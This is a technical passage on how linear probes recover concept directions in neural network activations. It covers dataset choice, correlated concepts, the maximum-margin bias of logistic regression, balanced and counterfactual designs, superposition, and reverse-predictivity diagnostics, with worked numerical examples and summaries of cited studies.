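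| Concept | AUROC, ADE20k | AUROC, Pascal | Cosine between the two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.966 | 0.930 | 0.267 |
| Box | 0.830 | 0.801 | 0.086 |
| Pole | 0.890 | 0.793 | 0.059 |
| Bag | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.006 |
| Rock | 0.926 | 0.828 | −0.024 |
| Mean of 32 concepts | 0.920 | 0.881 | 0.087 |

The probes detect their concepts well, yet the two vectors for one concept are almost perpendicular. In a layer with 512 entries, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the average similarity is only slightly above chance.

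Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the low cosines to differences between the collections. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Bedroom photographs in Pascal tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while those in ADE20k show the whole room. A probe for "bag" must therefore distinguish bags from quite different backgrounds in the two collections.

However, the photographs of bags changed along with the contrast examples, so the experiment measures the effect of replacing the whole dataset. Sampling error must also account for part of the gap, since some concepts appear in only a few per cent of the images. Comparing probes trained on separate halves of ADE20k would have shown how large that part is. Two probes can also score images alike even when the plain cosine between them is low, so it would help to know how well the ADE20k vectors detect the same concepts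 in Pascal.

The choice of collection also changed explanations that do not use concept vectors. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a sparse regression that predicts the network's output from the labelled objects in an image. For the class "hockey arena", the most important objects were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", the ADE20k list began with field and plant, while the Pascal list included tire and dog. The researchers also labelled 123 neurons with the object that activated each one most, and about half received very different labels from the two collections. One neuron was labelled as a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

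They advise taking probing examples from a distribution close to the network's training data. To compare candidate datasets, they retrained the network's last layer on each one to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained network agreed with the original on 75.7% of ADE20k images and 63.7% of Pascal images, which makes ADE20k the closer match. This advice is sensible for explaining how the network treats its usual inputs, but a familiar distribution has its own correlations between concepts, and a probe will learn those too.

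### Random, matched and opposite contrast sets

A small made-up example shows how the usual kinds of contrast set differ. Let the three entries of h measure stripes, dots and fabric, so that the displacement for stripes is (1, 0, 0). All the concept examples have stripes, none has dots, and 60% show fabric. The difference of means then depends on the contrast set as follows:

| Contrast set | Its mean | Difference of means | Alignment with stripes |
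|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.9, −0.1, 0.5) | 0.87 |
| Plain photographs, 60% of them fabric | (0, 0, 0.6) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Dotted photographs, 60% of them fabric | (0, 1, 0.6) | (1, −1, 0) | 0.71 |

Random photographs are easy to collect and resemble what the network normally sees, so they suit a detector that has to pick out stripes in everyday images. But the vector then includes everything that distinguishes the concept examples from an average photograph, which here means fabric as well as stripes. Some random photographs will also contain stripes. If a share q of them do, and these match the concept examples on average, the difference of means is multiplied by 1 − q but keeps its direction. Owen's limit also keeps its direction when the striped and unstriped photographs form two Gaussian clusters with the same covariance.

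Matching the two sets on fabric removes it from the difference of means because both sets then contain the same amount of it. Matching takes more work and only removes the properties the analyst thought to match, so some researchers edit a single input so that only the concept changes. Even after matching, a classifier's weights remain tilted away from the concept direction if the matched property is correlated with the concept's entry within the contrast set.

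Wenkmann and Garreau note that Kim and colleagues also proposed using examples of a contrary concept as the contrast. For stripes against dots, this gives a vector for "more stripes and fewer dots". If a class output rises along that vector, the network may be responding to the added stripes, the missing dots or both. An opposite works much better for concepts with two poles on one axis, such as positive and negative sentiment. If positive texts move the activation by v from neutral and negative texts move it by −v, the difference of means is 2v. This vector has the right direction and is twice as long as the one from comparing positive with neutral texts, so with the same variation within each class, a quarter as many examples give the same alignment.

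## Concepts that occur together in the examples

When two concepts occur together in the examples, a probe for one can also respond to the other, even if the network represents them along perpendicular directions. For example, photographs of stripes may show animals more often than other photographs do, and sentences that contradict an earlier sentence often contain "no" or "never".

### Two concepts in four combinations

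Suppose two concepts, z₁ and z₂, each take the value +1 or −1, and the activation is h = (z₁, z₂). We want a probe for the first concept, so the displacement and the read-out direction both point along (1, 0). The examples contain the four combinations in these proportions:

| | z₂ = +1 | z₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ = +1 | 45% | 5% |
| z₁ = −1 | 5% | 45% |

Half the examples have the first concept and half have the second, but the two have a correlation of 0.8. The second entry averages (45 − 5)/50 = 0.8 among examples with the first concept and −0.8 among the others. The difference of means is therefore proportional to (1, 0.8), with an alignment of 0.78.

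Least squares does better. It gives (1, 0), the only vector that fits the labels without error, because each label equals the example's first entry. The maximum-margin fit also gives (1, 0), which puts every example at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Tilting the boundary would bring either the common or the rare examples closer to it.

Without the two rare combinations, only the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) remain. The two entries of each are equal, so it is impossible to tell from the data which entry the label depends on. The difference of means, minimum-norm least squares and the maximum-margin fit all return the diagonal (1, 1), with an alignment of 0.71. If one of the rare combinations were kept, least squares and the maximum-margin fit would return (1, 0).

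With noise, the proportions also affect least squares. If both entries carry independent noise with variance 0.25, the second entry has a within-class variance of 0.61, of which 0.36 comes from the second concept. The linear discriminant S⁻¹d is then proportional to (1, 0.33), with an alignment of 0.95. The difference of means is misaligned with the displacement here, and the covariance turns the probe most of the way back, whereas in the earlier two-entry example it turned the probe away.

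The remaining tilt still pays. The second concept is evidence about the first when noise obscures it, so accuracy rises from 97.7% for (1, 0) to 98.5%. On the rare combinations, however, accuracy falls from 97.7% to 90%. Other proportions give these alignments:

| Share of rare combinations | Correlation | Difference of means | Least squares, no noise | Least squares, noise variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
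| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0% | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Skewed proportions always bias the difference of means, but they bias least squares only when there is noise. Missing combinations defeat every estimator.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found a similar pattern in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They repeated some of the sentences so that positive sentiment and science occurred together more often, then trained logistic-regression probes. The correlation between each probe's score and the true label on test sentences held steady until the correlation between the two concepts reached 0.5, then fell. The noisy example behaves the same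 way, because if the test data contain the four combinations equally often, the score's correlation with the concept is 0.89 times the alignment in the last column. Mueller and colleagues also note that no method can separate two fully correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that a couple of counterexamples make it possible in theory.

### The direction of an unpenalised logistic regression

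On separable examples, w grows without limit, but its direction still converges. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent with a small enough step size behaves as

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where t is the number of steps and ŵ is the maximum-margin vector, the shortest w for which y(w·h) is at least 1 for every example. The remainder ρ(t) grows far more slowly than log t, so w turns towards ŵ from any starting point.

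This happens because of the tail of the loss. Once the probe classifies every example correctly by a wide margin, each example is weighted in the gradient by about exp(−y(w·h)). As w grows, the weights on the examples nearest the boundary become exponentially larger than the rest. In the end, w is a positively weighted sum of those nearest examples (each multiplied by its label), which is the condition that defines the maximum-margin vector. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the maximum-margin rule to the minimum-norm rule in regression, since each picks one of infinitely many solutions that fit the training data perfectly.

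The turn is very slow. The loss falls as 1/t, but the distance between the direction of w and its limit usually shrinks only as 1/log t. We can follow it exactly in the noiseless four-combination example, starting from w = 0 with small steps and no offset. At first every example pulls equally, so w points along the difference of means. After that:

| Training time (steps × step size) | Weights proportional to | Angle to (1, 0) |
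|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0.80) | 39° |
| 10 | (1, 0.56) | 29° |
| 100 | (1, 0.28) | 16° |
| 1,000 | (1, 0.17) | 10° |
| 1,000,000 | (1, 0.08) | 5° |

The probe classifies all the training examples correctly from the first step, so accuracy doesn't show how much further the probe's direction will turn. If training stops early, that direction lies somewhere between the difference of means and the maximum-margin direction.

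Soudry and colleagues describe several cases where training may not converge to the maximum-margin direction. Adam, a training algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight, can converge to a different direction. A penalty of fixed strength also generally gives a different direction. If the software treats the offset b as the weight of an extra entry that always equals 1, the limit minimises ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖², which can change the direction of w.

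### When the widest gap uses the other concept

The maximum-margin fit succeeded in the four-combination example because the rare examples lay as close to the boundary as the common ones. Suppose we move the rare examples from (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to (2, −1) and (−2, 1). The first entry still separates the classes perfectly, but the maximum-margin direction becomes (2, 1), with an alignment of 0.89. If we move them to (3, −1) and (−3, 1), it becomes the diagonal, with an alignment of 0.71, which is the same result as fitting without the rare examples. Adding more examples at these two positions would not change the maximum-margin direction. The difference of means has an alignment of 0.83 with the rare examples at these positions, so it is now the better estimate.

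Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove a general version, their Lemma 3.1. They choose conditions that ought to favour the probe:

- The entries of h split into two groups. Changing the concept changes only the first group, and the second group encodes something else.
- The first group alone separates the concept's two labels perfectly.
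- The activations are centred so that the probe needs no offset.

The "clean" probe is the maximum-margin probe that uses only the first group, and its margin points are the examples nearest its boundary. The lemma is that if the second group also separates the labels of these margin points, the maximum-margin probe trained on all the entries gives the second group non-zero weight. The second group doesn't have to predict the label for any other example, and using it doesn't improve accuracy.

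The proof rotates the clean weight vector by a small angle θ towards a direction in the second group that separates the margin points, keeping the vector's length fixed. This lowers the first group's contribution by a fraction of about θ²/2, but raises the scores of the margin points by an amount proportional to θ. When θ is small enough, the gain exceeds the loss, so every margin point moves away from the boundary. All other examples began further out, so a small rotation can't bring them as close as the margin points were. The rotated probe therefore has a wider margin than the clean one, so the clean probe was not the maximum-margin solution.

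If the concept occupies a single entry, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. A probe that spreads its weight over other entries without becoming longer must put less weight on the concept's entry, which lowers the score of every margin point. The other entries can make up the shortfall for all the margin points only if they separate those points.

With two or more concept entries, the condition is no longer necessary. Take the positive examples (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1) and their negatives, where the first two entries encode the concept. The clean probe is (1, 1, 0). The third entry doesn't separate the clean probe's margin points, because it has opposite signs in the two positive examples. But the full maximum-margin probe is proportional to (4, 7, 1), so it gives the third entry some weight and the first two unequal weights.

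Kumar and colleagues' lemma extends a result from *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020). The earlier result concerns a misleading feature with two values, and it divides the examples into a majority that follows the correlation and a minority that breaks it. In a high-dimensional space, a short weight vector can separate a small minority using accidental features of its few members. The classifier can then use the misleading feature for the majority and treat the minority as exceptions.

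This is a serious problem for probes because activations have so many entries. Suppose each activation in the four-combination example also has noise spread over thousands of other entries, with a total squared length of about 40. With 18 common and 2 rare examples, the maximum-margin probe gives the second concept about 0.68 times the weight of the first. With 90 common and 10 rare examples, the ratio falls to about 0.42. Without the extra entries, the ratio would be zero in both cases. In theory, a few counterexamples are enough to identify the direction, but with this much noise a probe needs many.

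### Accurate probes for an absent concept

Kumar and colleagues also tested what happens when the network does not encode the concept. They trained text classifiers on a main task, using only examples that shared the same value of a second concept, so the classifiers had no reason to encode that second concept. In an artificial dataset, the main task was to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the second concept was the length of the text. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the main task was to detect contradictions, and the second concept was the presence of negation words.

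They then trained probes for the second concept on datasets in which its label agreed with the main-task label in a share κ of examples, with κ ranging from 0.5 upwards. At κ = 0.5, the probes were right about half the time, as they should be for a concept that the network doesn't encode. Their accuracy rose with κ. A probe that reads only the main-task label is right in a share κ of cases, as long as the test data have the same correlation. At κ = 0.9, the value in the four-combination example, such a probe would be 90% accurate for the second concept even if the network didn't encode it.

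A correlated concept also inflated probe accuracy when the model did encode the probed concept. When the artificial-text model encoded length, the probe's accuracy was about 94.5% at κ = 0.5 and higher at larger κ. Kumar and colleagues compared each probe with a clean probe on the examples that broke the correlation, and found that reliance on the main-task label grew with κ. They also prove that removing a concept along such a probe's direction can damage the main-task information.

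*Probing the Probes* reports a related test on photographs. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as horses, the researchers trained a probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then collected 50 other images without the object that the probe misclassified as containing it, and trained a second probe to separate these from the original 50 negatives. No image used to train the second probe contained the object, but the probe still detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first probe. The weight vectors of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets.

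The accuracy is strong evidence that much of the signal comes from backgrounds and accompanying objects. The cosine similarity is weaker evidence because both probes used the same 50 negative examples, and the first probe selected the positive images for the second.

These probes had the wrong directions even though they had equal numbers of positive and negative images. Class sizes do not affect what each class mean converges to, so they do not bias the direction of a difference-of-means probe. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes the use of exactly 5,000 examples per class as a safeguard against class-imbalance bias in that direction, but there was no such bias to remove. The error depends on how often the other concepts occur within each class. The four-combination example has equal classes, and its difference of means is still 39 degrees off.

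### Balanced designs

A balanced factorial design includes every combination of the concepts equally often. In the four-combination example, when each combination makes up 25% of the data, the difference of means, least squares and the maximum-margin fit all converge to (1, 0), with or without noise.

Balance doesn't remove the tilt that arises when the displacements themselves are not perpendicular, as in the texts about cats and happiness.

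Schouten and Bloem used a balanced design to separate truth from negation. For each city, they wrote four statements: that it is in the correct country, that it is in a wrong country, and the negation of each. Three properties describe these statements:

| Statement | True? | Correct country? | Affirmative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No | Yes |
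| Paris is not in France | No | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No | No |

Any two of the columns agree in exactly half the rows, so the three properties are uncorrelated. The first two rows alone include no example where "true" and "correct country" differ. Missing combinations like these caused the failures on negated statements that Poulis and colleagues found.

In Llama-2-7B, the first three directions that Schouten and Bloem extracted from the full design separated the statements by truth, by correct country and by negation, in that order. They conclude that the model encodes the three properties along perpendicular directions. The clean separation is evidence that the model encodes these properties, but the method would return perpendicular directions for any model, because it computes the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix.

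The number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no concept, so a full design for ten concepts has 1,024. If the activation is a sum of concept vectors, the difference of means works without a full design, as long as every other concept is equally common in the two classes. As with matched contrast sets, researchers can balance only the concepts they think of, and some combinations may be too rare for them to collect enough natural examples.

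### Reweighting

Researchers can give rare combinations more weight, but this only works if every combination has some examples. In the four-combination example, counting each rare example nine times restores the balance, and the difference of means and noisy least squares both return to (1, 0). The estimate becomes less precise because it relies heavily on a few examples. With 100 examples, 10 of them rare, it is about as precise as an estimate from 36 equally weighted examples. Discarding common examples until the combinations balance would be worse, because it would leave only 20.

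Reweighting also fails for logistic regression when the examples are separable and training runs long enough. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) shows that w ends up in the same maximum-margin direction as in ordinary, unweighted training (ERM), as long as each example's weight settles at a positive value. This result covers a broad class of methods, including ones that change the weights during training. In the version of the example with rare activations at (3, −1) and (−3, 1), the limiting direction is therefore the diagonal, whatever positive values the weights settle at.

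Training never reaches the limit, though. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) finds that when the examples are separable, importance weights change neither the limit nor the 1/log t rate, but can speed up the early steps. In the original four-combination example, counting each rare example nine times puts w along (1, 0) from the first step, instead of 39 degrees away from it. The paper also shows that the weights affect the solution when the examples are not separable.

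Changing the loss is another option. The maximum-margin limit depends on a loss that decays exponentially for well-classified examples. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that with a loss that decays only as a power of the margin, the final direction depends on the importance weights. With a penalty of fixed strength, the direction also depends on these weights, because the best w is then finite.

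### Pairs that differ only in the concept

Counterfactual pairs, in which two inputs differ only in the concept, remove co-occurrence from the data. Changing only the first concept turns the common activation (1, 1) into (−1, 1), one of the rare combinations. Both inputs in a pair share every other property, so the pairs are balanced for all other concepts, labelled or not.

The difference within a pair therefore estimates the displacement v, no matter how skewed the starting inputs are. Jiang and colleagues call these differences steering vectors because adding one to an activation should change the concept. But a classifier trained on the same paired activations still estimates a read-out direction.

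In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) used counterfactual pairs for 27 yes-or-no concepts to compute a difference vector and a classifier's weight vector for each concept, then scaled every vector to length 1. In models from the Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek families, the table of inner products between the two kinds of vector was close to the identity matrix, with values near 1 for matching concepts and lower values elsewhere.

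This result is less informative about v and u than it appears. The theory predicts that a concept's weight vector has an inner product of 1 with its own displacement and 0 with the others. The cat and happiness vectors satisfy this exactly, yet the cosine between v and u for cats is only 0.71, so the theory doesn't require the two vectors to align. Small samples alone could produce the alignment. When a maximum-margin classifier is trained on one pair, its weight vector always points along the difference between the two examples. With only a few pairs in thousands of dimensions, the weight vector tends to stay close to the pairs' average difference.

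Good pairs are hard to make. Liu and colleagues note that even human annotators struggle to write sentences that differ in only one concept. Kumar and colleagues point out that for many sensitive concepts, nobody knows what the correct edit would be. For example, one of their datasets labels tweets by the author's gender, and no particular word in a tweet determines that. They add that the results depend on how varied the pairs are and whether they capture every aspect of the concept.

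When an edit changes more than intended, the average difference includes the average side effect, which is zero only if side effects are equally common in both directions. Suppose that adding the first concept also switches the second concept on in 30% of pairs and off in 10%. The average difference is then (2, 0.4), which is proportional to (1, 0.2). More pairs would make the estimate of (1, 0.2) more precise but would not move it toward (1, 0).

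Researchers can sometimes choose examples so that the contribution of a co-occurring concept cancels. For instance, negating a statement changes its truth, but also makes an affirmative sentence negative. If every true version is affirmative, the average difference between true and false versions includes the direction for affirmative sentences. To avoid this, researchers can start half of the pairs from a true statement ("Paris is in France") and half from a false one ("Paris is in Australia"). The word "not" is then in the false version in the first half and in the true version in the second, so its contribution to the average cancels.

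Cancellation requires labels that put the differences in a consistent order. Schouten and Bloem's method uses no labels and looks for directions along which the two versions of a pair contrast strongly, whichever version is true. They applied it to COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, where each pair of prompts gives one of two possible answers. The strongest direction tracked sentiment, separating answers like "His guests went hungry" from answers like "His guests were gracious", and predicted the right answer no better than chance. The second-strongest direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time. For COPA, two eigenvalues of the method's matrix were clearly larger than the rest, compared with one for datasets that isolated truth well. Before interpreting any direction, researchers can treat a second large eigenvalue as a sign that their pairs differ in more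 than one way.

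## When the representation has no single recoverable direction

A concept can have a consistent displacement direction v but no accurate read-out direction u. In that case, no choice of training data gives an accurate linear probe, even with balanced designs or counterfactual pairs. Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of concept vectors, each multiplied by its concept's value. Linear accessibility means that every concept also has a vector u whose inner product with the activation is within a small error ε of that concept's value. Linear representation does not guarantee linear accessibility under superposition, where a network encodes more concepts than its activations have dimensions.

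### Three concepts in two dimensions

In a survey of the subject, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) place three concept vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The three vectors add up to zero, so for any read-out vector u, the dot products u·v₁, u·v₂ and u·v₃ also add up to zero. If the read-out responds to concept 1 with +1, its responses to the other two concepts must total −1. With u = v₁, each of those two responses is −0.5. A different u can shift this interference from one concept to the other, but no u can remove it.

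The activation may still contain the value of concept 1. If no value is negative and at most two concepts are active (non-zero), then

z₁ = max(0, h₁ + |h₂|/√3)

where h₁ and h₂ are the two entries of the activation. This rule is exact but not linear. The condition z₁ > 0.5 has a flat boundary in the space of concept values, but in the activation plane the boundary bends at the point (0.5, 0), with one arm along v₂ and the other along v₃. The best local read-out is (1, 0.58) above the horizontal axis and (1, −0.58) below it, so it depends on where the activation lies. If all three concepts are equally active, the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none is active, and no rule of any kind can tell the two cases apart.

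A low linear probe score is weak evidence that a network doesn't encode a concept. Shi and colleagues encode two yes-or-no concepts in a single number, h = z₁ − z₂. If the concepts are independent and equally common, the best linear read-out explains half the variance of each, however rare they are. A nonlinear rule that reads positive h as concept 1 and negative h as concept 2 fails only when both concepts occur together, so it explains 99% of the variance when each occurs in 1% of inputs.

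### How many dimensions recovery takes

Suppose a network encodes m concepts in activations with D entries, and at most k concepts are active in any input. To recover the concept values, a non-linear decoder needs D to be on the order of k log(m/k). This result comes from compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, and it requires suitably arranged concept vectors, such as random ones. For each activation, the decoder searches the sets of concept values that reproduce it for the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

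Linear recovery needs more dimensions because one fixed vector u has to work for every combination of active concepts. In the worst case, the cross-talk from all k active concepts has the same sign, so each overlap u·vⱼ has to stay below about ε/k. The largest overlaps between m random directions in D dimensions are roughly √(log m / D), so D must be on the order of k² log m / ε².

Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement does much better. If D is below the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), some read-out vector overlaps with at least 2k other concepts by more than ε/k. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, and an input with exactly k of these same-sign concepts active makes the error exceed ε. Applying a threshold or another increasing function to the score doesn't help much, because it can't change how the probe ranks activations.

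*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) applies these formulas to a million concepts with 100 active at once. It estimates that non-linear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical language-model activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two.

Both figures are calculated with unknown constants set to 1. In small simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that non-linear recovery needed about twice as many dimensions as its formula gives. Here that would be 1,840, which still fits. The figure of 20,000 is less reliable because, with these numbers, Garg and colleagues' lower bound applies only if ε exceeds 2.2, although the concept values lie between −1 and 1. The random directions in their upper bound would need 2.2 million dimensions for ε = 0.5, which is more than one per concept. So 20,000 is not a real threshold,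 though the example shows how quickly the number of dimensions needed for linear recovery grows with k.

Typical combinations are also much easier than the worst one. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, draws the concept vectors at random and fixes the active concepts independently of them. The cross-talk terms then have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum grows as √k instead of k. Without noise, a linear read-out recovers all m values to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

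D ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

For a million concepts with 100 active, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the requirement is about 15,300 dimensions. It now grows in proportion to k, though some combinations will still fail.

Reading one concept is easier than reading a million at once. Suppose the representation has D = 4,096 dimensions and 100 concepts with random directions are active, each with value 1. The cross-talk in a read-out along the concept's direction v then has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or 0.16. A threshold at 0.5 lies 3.2 standard deviations from each class average, so the probe classifies 99.93% of a balanced test set correctly. But a balanced test set hides how poorly the probe detects rare concepts, and the average concept here occurs in only one input in 10,000. At that frequency, the same probe produces about seven false alarms for every correct detection, and even the best linear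 read-out explains only 0.4% of the variance in the concept's value.

Concept vectors in a trained network need not be random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which occur together and may have similar directions. Cross-talk between them makes each easier to detect on ordinary text, but causes errors on phrases like "Christmas in July".

### Combinations missing from the training data

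Barin-Pacela and colleagues study such unusual combinations with three concepts in two dimensions. Two concepts are active in each input, and the probe has to detect whether z₁ is above 0.5. The training examples pair concept 1 with concept 2, or concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3.

If the vectors are 120 degrees apart and active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one linear probe classifies all the training examples correctly. Its score is z₁ − z₃, so all its cross-talk comes from concept 3, which never appears with concept 1 in training. The held-out examples pair these two concepts. Concept 3 then lowers the score, and the probe detects only a quarter of the positive examples.

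| Pairs in the training data | Score of the best linear probe | Accuracy, concepts 1 and 2 | Accuracy, concepts 1 and 3 | Accuracy, concepts 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2, 2 with 3 | z₁ − z₃ | 100% | 62.5% | 100% |
| All three, equally common | z₁ − z₂/2 − z₃/2 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 100% |

Training on all three pairs raises the average accuracy from 87.5% to 91.7%, and no linear probe does better. The second probe points exactly along v₁, yet it misclassifies one in eight of the inputs that contain concept 1. More varied combinations help when a good read-out direction exists but the examples don't determine it, as with the texts about cats and happiness. Here no such direction exists, so more varied combinations only lead to a better compromise.

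The theorem of Uselis and colleagues sets a related limit, since it says that probes can transfer reliably to all combinations of concepts only if the concepts' displacements are perpendicular. It also covers training sets that contain just over half of all the combinations of yes-or-no concepts. An activation with D entries has room for only D perpendicular directions, so with more concepts than entries, some of these training sets must give probes that fail or disagree. However, the theorem assumes that probes must succeed on every combination, including those with most of the concepts active. A network whose inputs always have few active concepts can work with fewer entries than concepts.

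Barin-Pacela and colleagues also ran larger simulations, with 50 to 10,000 concepts. The concepts active alongside concept 1 came from the first half of the list in training and from the second half in the test. The researchers compared a linear probe with sparse coding, which searches a "dictionary" of concept vectors for a few that add up to each activation. They either supplied the dictionary or learned it from unlabelled activations.

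Accuracy on the held-out combinations was about 97% at every size with the true dictionary. With a learned dictionary, it was 92% for up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for the linear probe. In a separate test with 100 concepts (10 of them active) and 47 entries, the corresponding figures were 88% and 68%. The activations therefore contained information that the linear probes missed.

Learning the dictionary became the obstacle as the number of concepts grew. With 5,000 concepts, the learned vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and sparse coding fell behind the linear probe. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary together with a network that computes the concept values in one pass, did not consistently outperform linear probes at any size. Replacing the single pass with a separate search for each activation didn't help, because the dictionary vectors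 were wrong.

There is much less evidence from real language models. On eight text-classification tasks, sparse coding with a learned dictionary beat linear probes by an average of 0.2 percentage points in both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. These tasks don't hold out any combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark for natural text that does. The simulations show how superposition can make a probe fail, but they don't measure how often this happens in language models.

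### Accurate probes on random features

A linear probe can also succeed when training has not led the network to represent the concept specifically. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can accurately read almost any smooth property of the input from a wide enough layer of random features.

Suppose every entry of h is a random non-linear function of the input. We can write the value of a suitably smooth concept as a weighted average over all the functions that the random process could produce. A layer with D entries samples D of these functions, and the same weighted average over the sample estimates the concept's value with a squared error that shrinks as 1/D. These weights form a linear probe on an untrained layer. With enough labelled examples, an ordinary fit will find a probe at least as good.

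Kutluozen and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard, the linear world model. They write the activation as

h = μ + Wz + e

where μ is the mean activation, z contains the values of a chosen set of concepts (rescaled to be uncorrelated with variance 1), W holds one vector per rescaled value, and e is the part of the activation uncorrelated with z. The network is a linear world model of those concepts, with residual level σ², if the total variance of e is at most σ² times that of Wz. When σ² is small, the chosen concepts account for most of the variation in the activations.

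An ordinary probe predicts the concepts from the activation, and its forward R² is the share of the concepts' variance that it explains. Reverse predictivity fits a regression in the other direction, from the concepts to the whole activation:

reverse R² = variance of Wz / (variance of Wz + variance of e)

Suppose two entries of a representation hold two concepts exactly and 1,000 other entries hold unrelated values, all with variance 1. Predicting the concepts from the representation gives a forward R² of 1, but predicting the representation from the concepts gives a reverse R² of only 0.002.

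For a single yes-or-no concept, the reverse regression gives the difference of means d. Reverse R² is then p(1 − p)‖d‖² divided by the total variance of the activations, where p is the share of examples with the concept. Even when reverse R² is low, d can be practical to estimate. In the earlier case, about 185 examples per class gave an alignment of 0.95, although reverse R² would be 2.4%.

Kutluozen and colleagues add a ceiling and two further diagnostics:

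- The ceiling on reverse R² is the share of variance in the r leading principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. Here r is the number of independent concept values.
- Spectral concentration rescales these r components to equal variance and measures how much of their variation the concepts explain linearly.
- The transfer test trains a probe under one condition, such as a drawing style, and tests it under another.

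### The same probe score from different networks

To test the diagnostics, Kutluozen and colleagues drew points from a square and converted each point's two coordinates into 256 random cosine features. They trained small non-linear networks to recover the coordinates from these features, with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. At a width of 1,024, the results were:

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
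|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 |
| Random, untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 |

Forward R² doesn't distinguish the three networks. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay raises reverse R² because it penalises the large weights needed to read a value from a low-variance direction. Probes generalised almost equally well in the two trained networks. When the researchers fitted probes to points near the centre of the square and tested them on points further out, R² was 1.000 with weight decay and 0.996 without.

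They then tested six pretrained vision transformers on cartoon scenes of four people and two animals, using the 12 position coordinates as the concepts. The probes' forward R² was 0.86–0.91 on each network's summary vector, but reverse R² was only 0.17–0.26, or 26–38% of the ceiling. Untrained versions had a reverse R² of 0.02–0.03. Within the DINOv3 family, from the smallest model to the largest, forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. On photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, two pretrained models reached 28–36% of the ceiling, compared with 7–11% for untrained versions.

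Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretraining adds structure aligned with the concepts but falls well short of a linear world model. The evidence is stronger for the shortfall than for the added structure. In a control on the cartoon scenes, raw images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels had a forward R² of 0.995 and a reverse R² of 0.17, about the same as the lowest-scoring pretrained transformer. A higher reverse R² than an untrained network's therefore doesn't show that a model has organised its input around the concepts.

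The comparison with untrained networks reversed on dSprites, whose images each show one simple shape. Pretrained DINOv3 had a higher forward R² than the untrained network (0.42 against 0.16) but a much lower reverse R² (0.09 against 0.61). Position and size account for much of the pixel variation in these images, so an untrained network that stays close to the pixels gets a high reverse R² without having learned anything.

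### Low-variance directions can still matter

A concept's direction can be real even when its reverse R² is low, because reverse R² depends on the scale of each entry in the activation, and a later layer can compensate for a small scale with large weights. Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated entries with variance 1, and the first encodes the concept. Reverse R² is then 0.5. If we divide the first entry by 10 and the next layer multiplies it by 10, the network's output stays the same, but reverse R² falls to about 0.01.

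We should also expect low values under superposition. If 10,000 uncorrelated concepts contribute equally to the variance of the activations, any 40 of them account for 0.4% of it, even though the activation is exactly a sum of concept vectors. Kutluozen and colleagues accept that their variance-based measures underweight concepts on sparse, low-variance or superposed directions. A low score therefore shows only that the chosen concepts do not dominate the activation.

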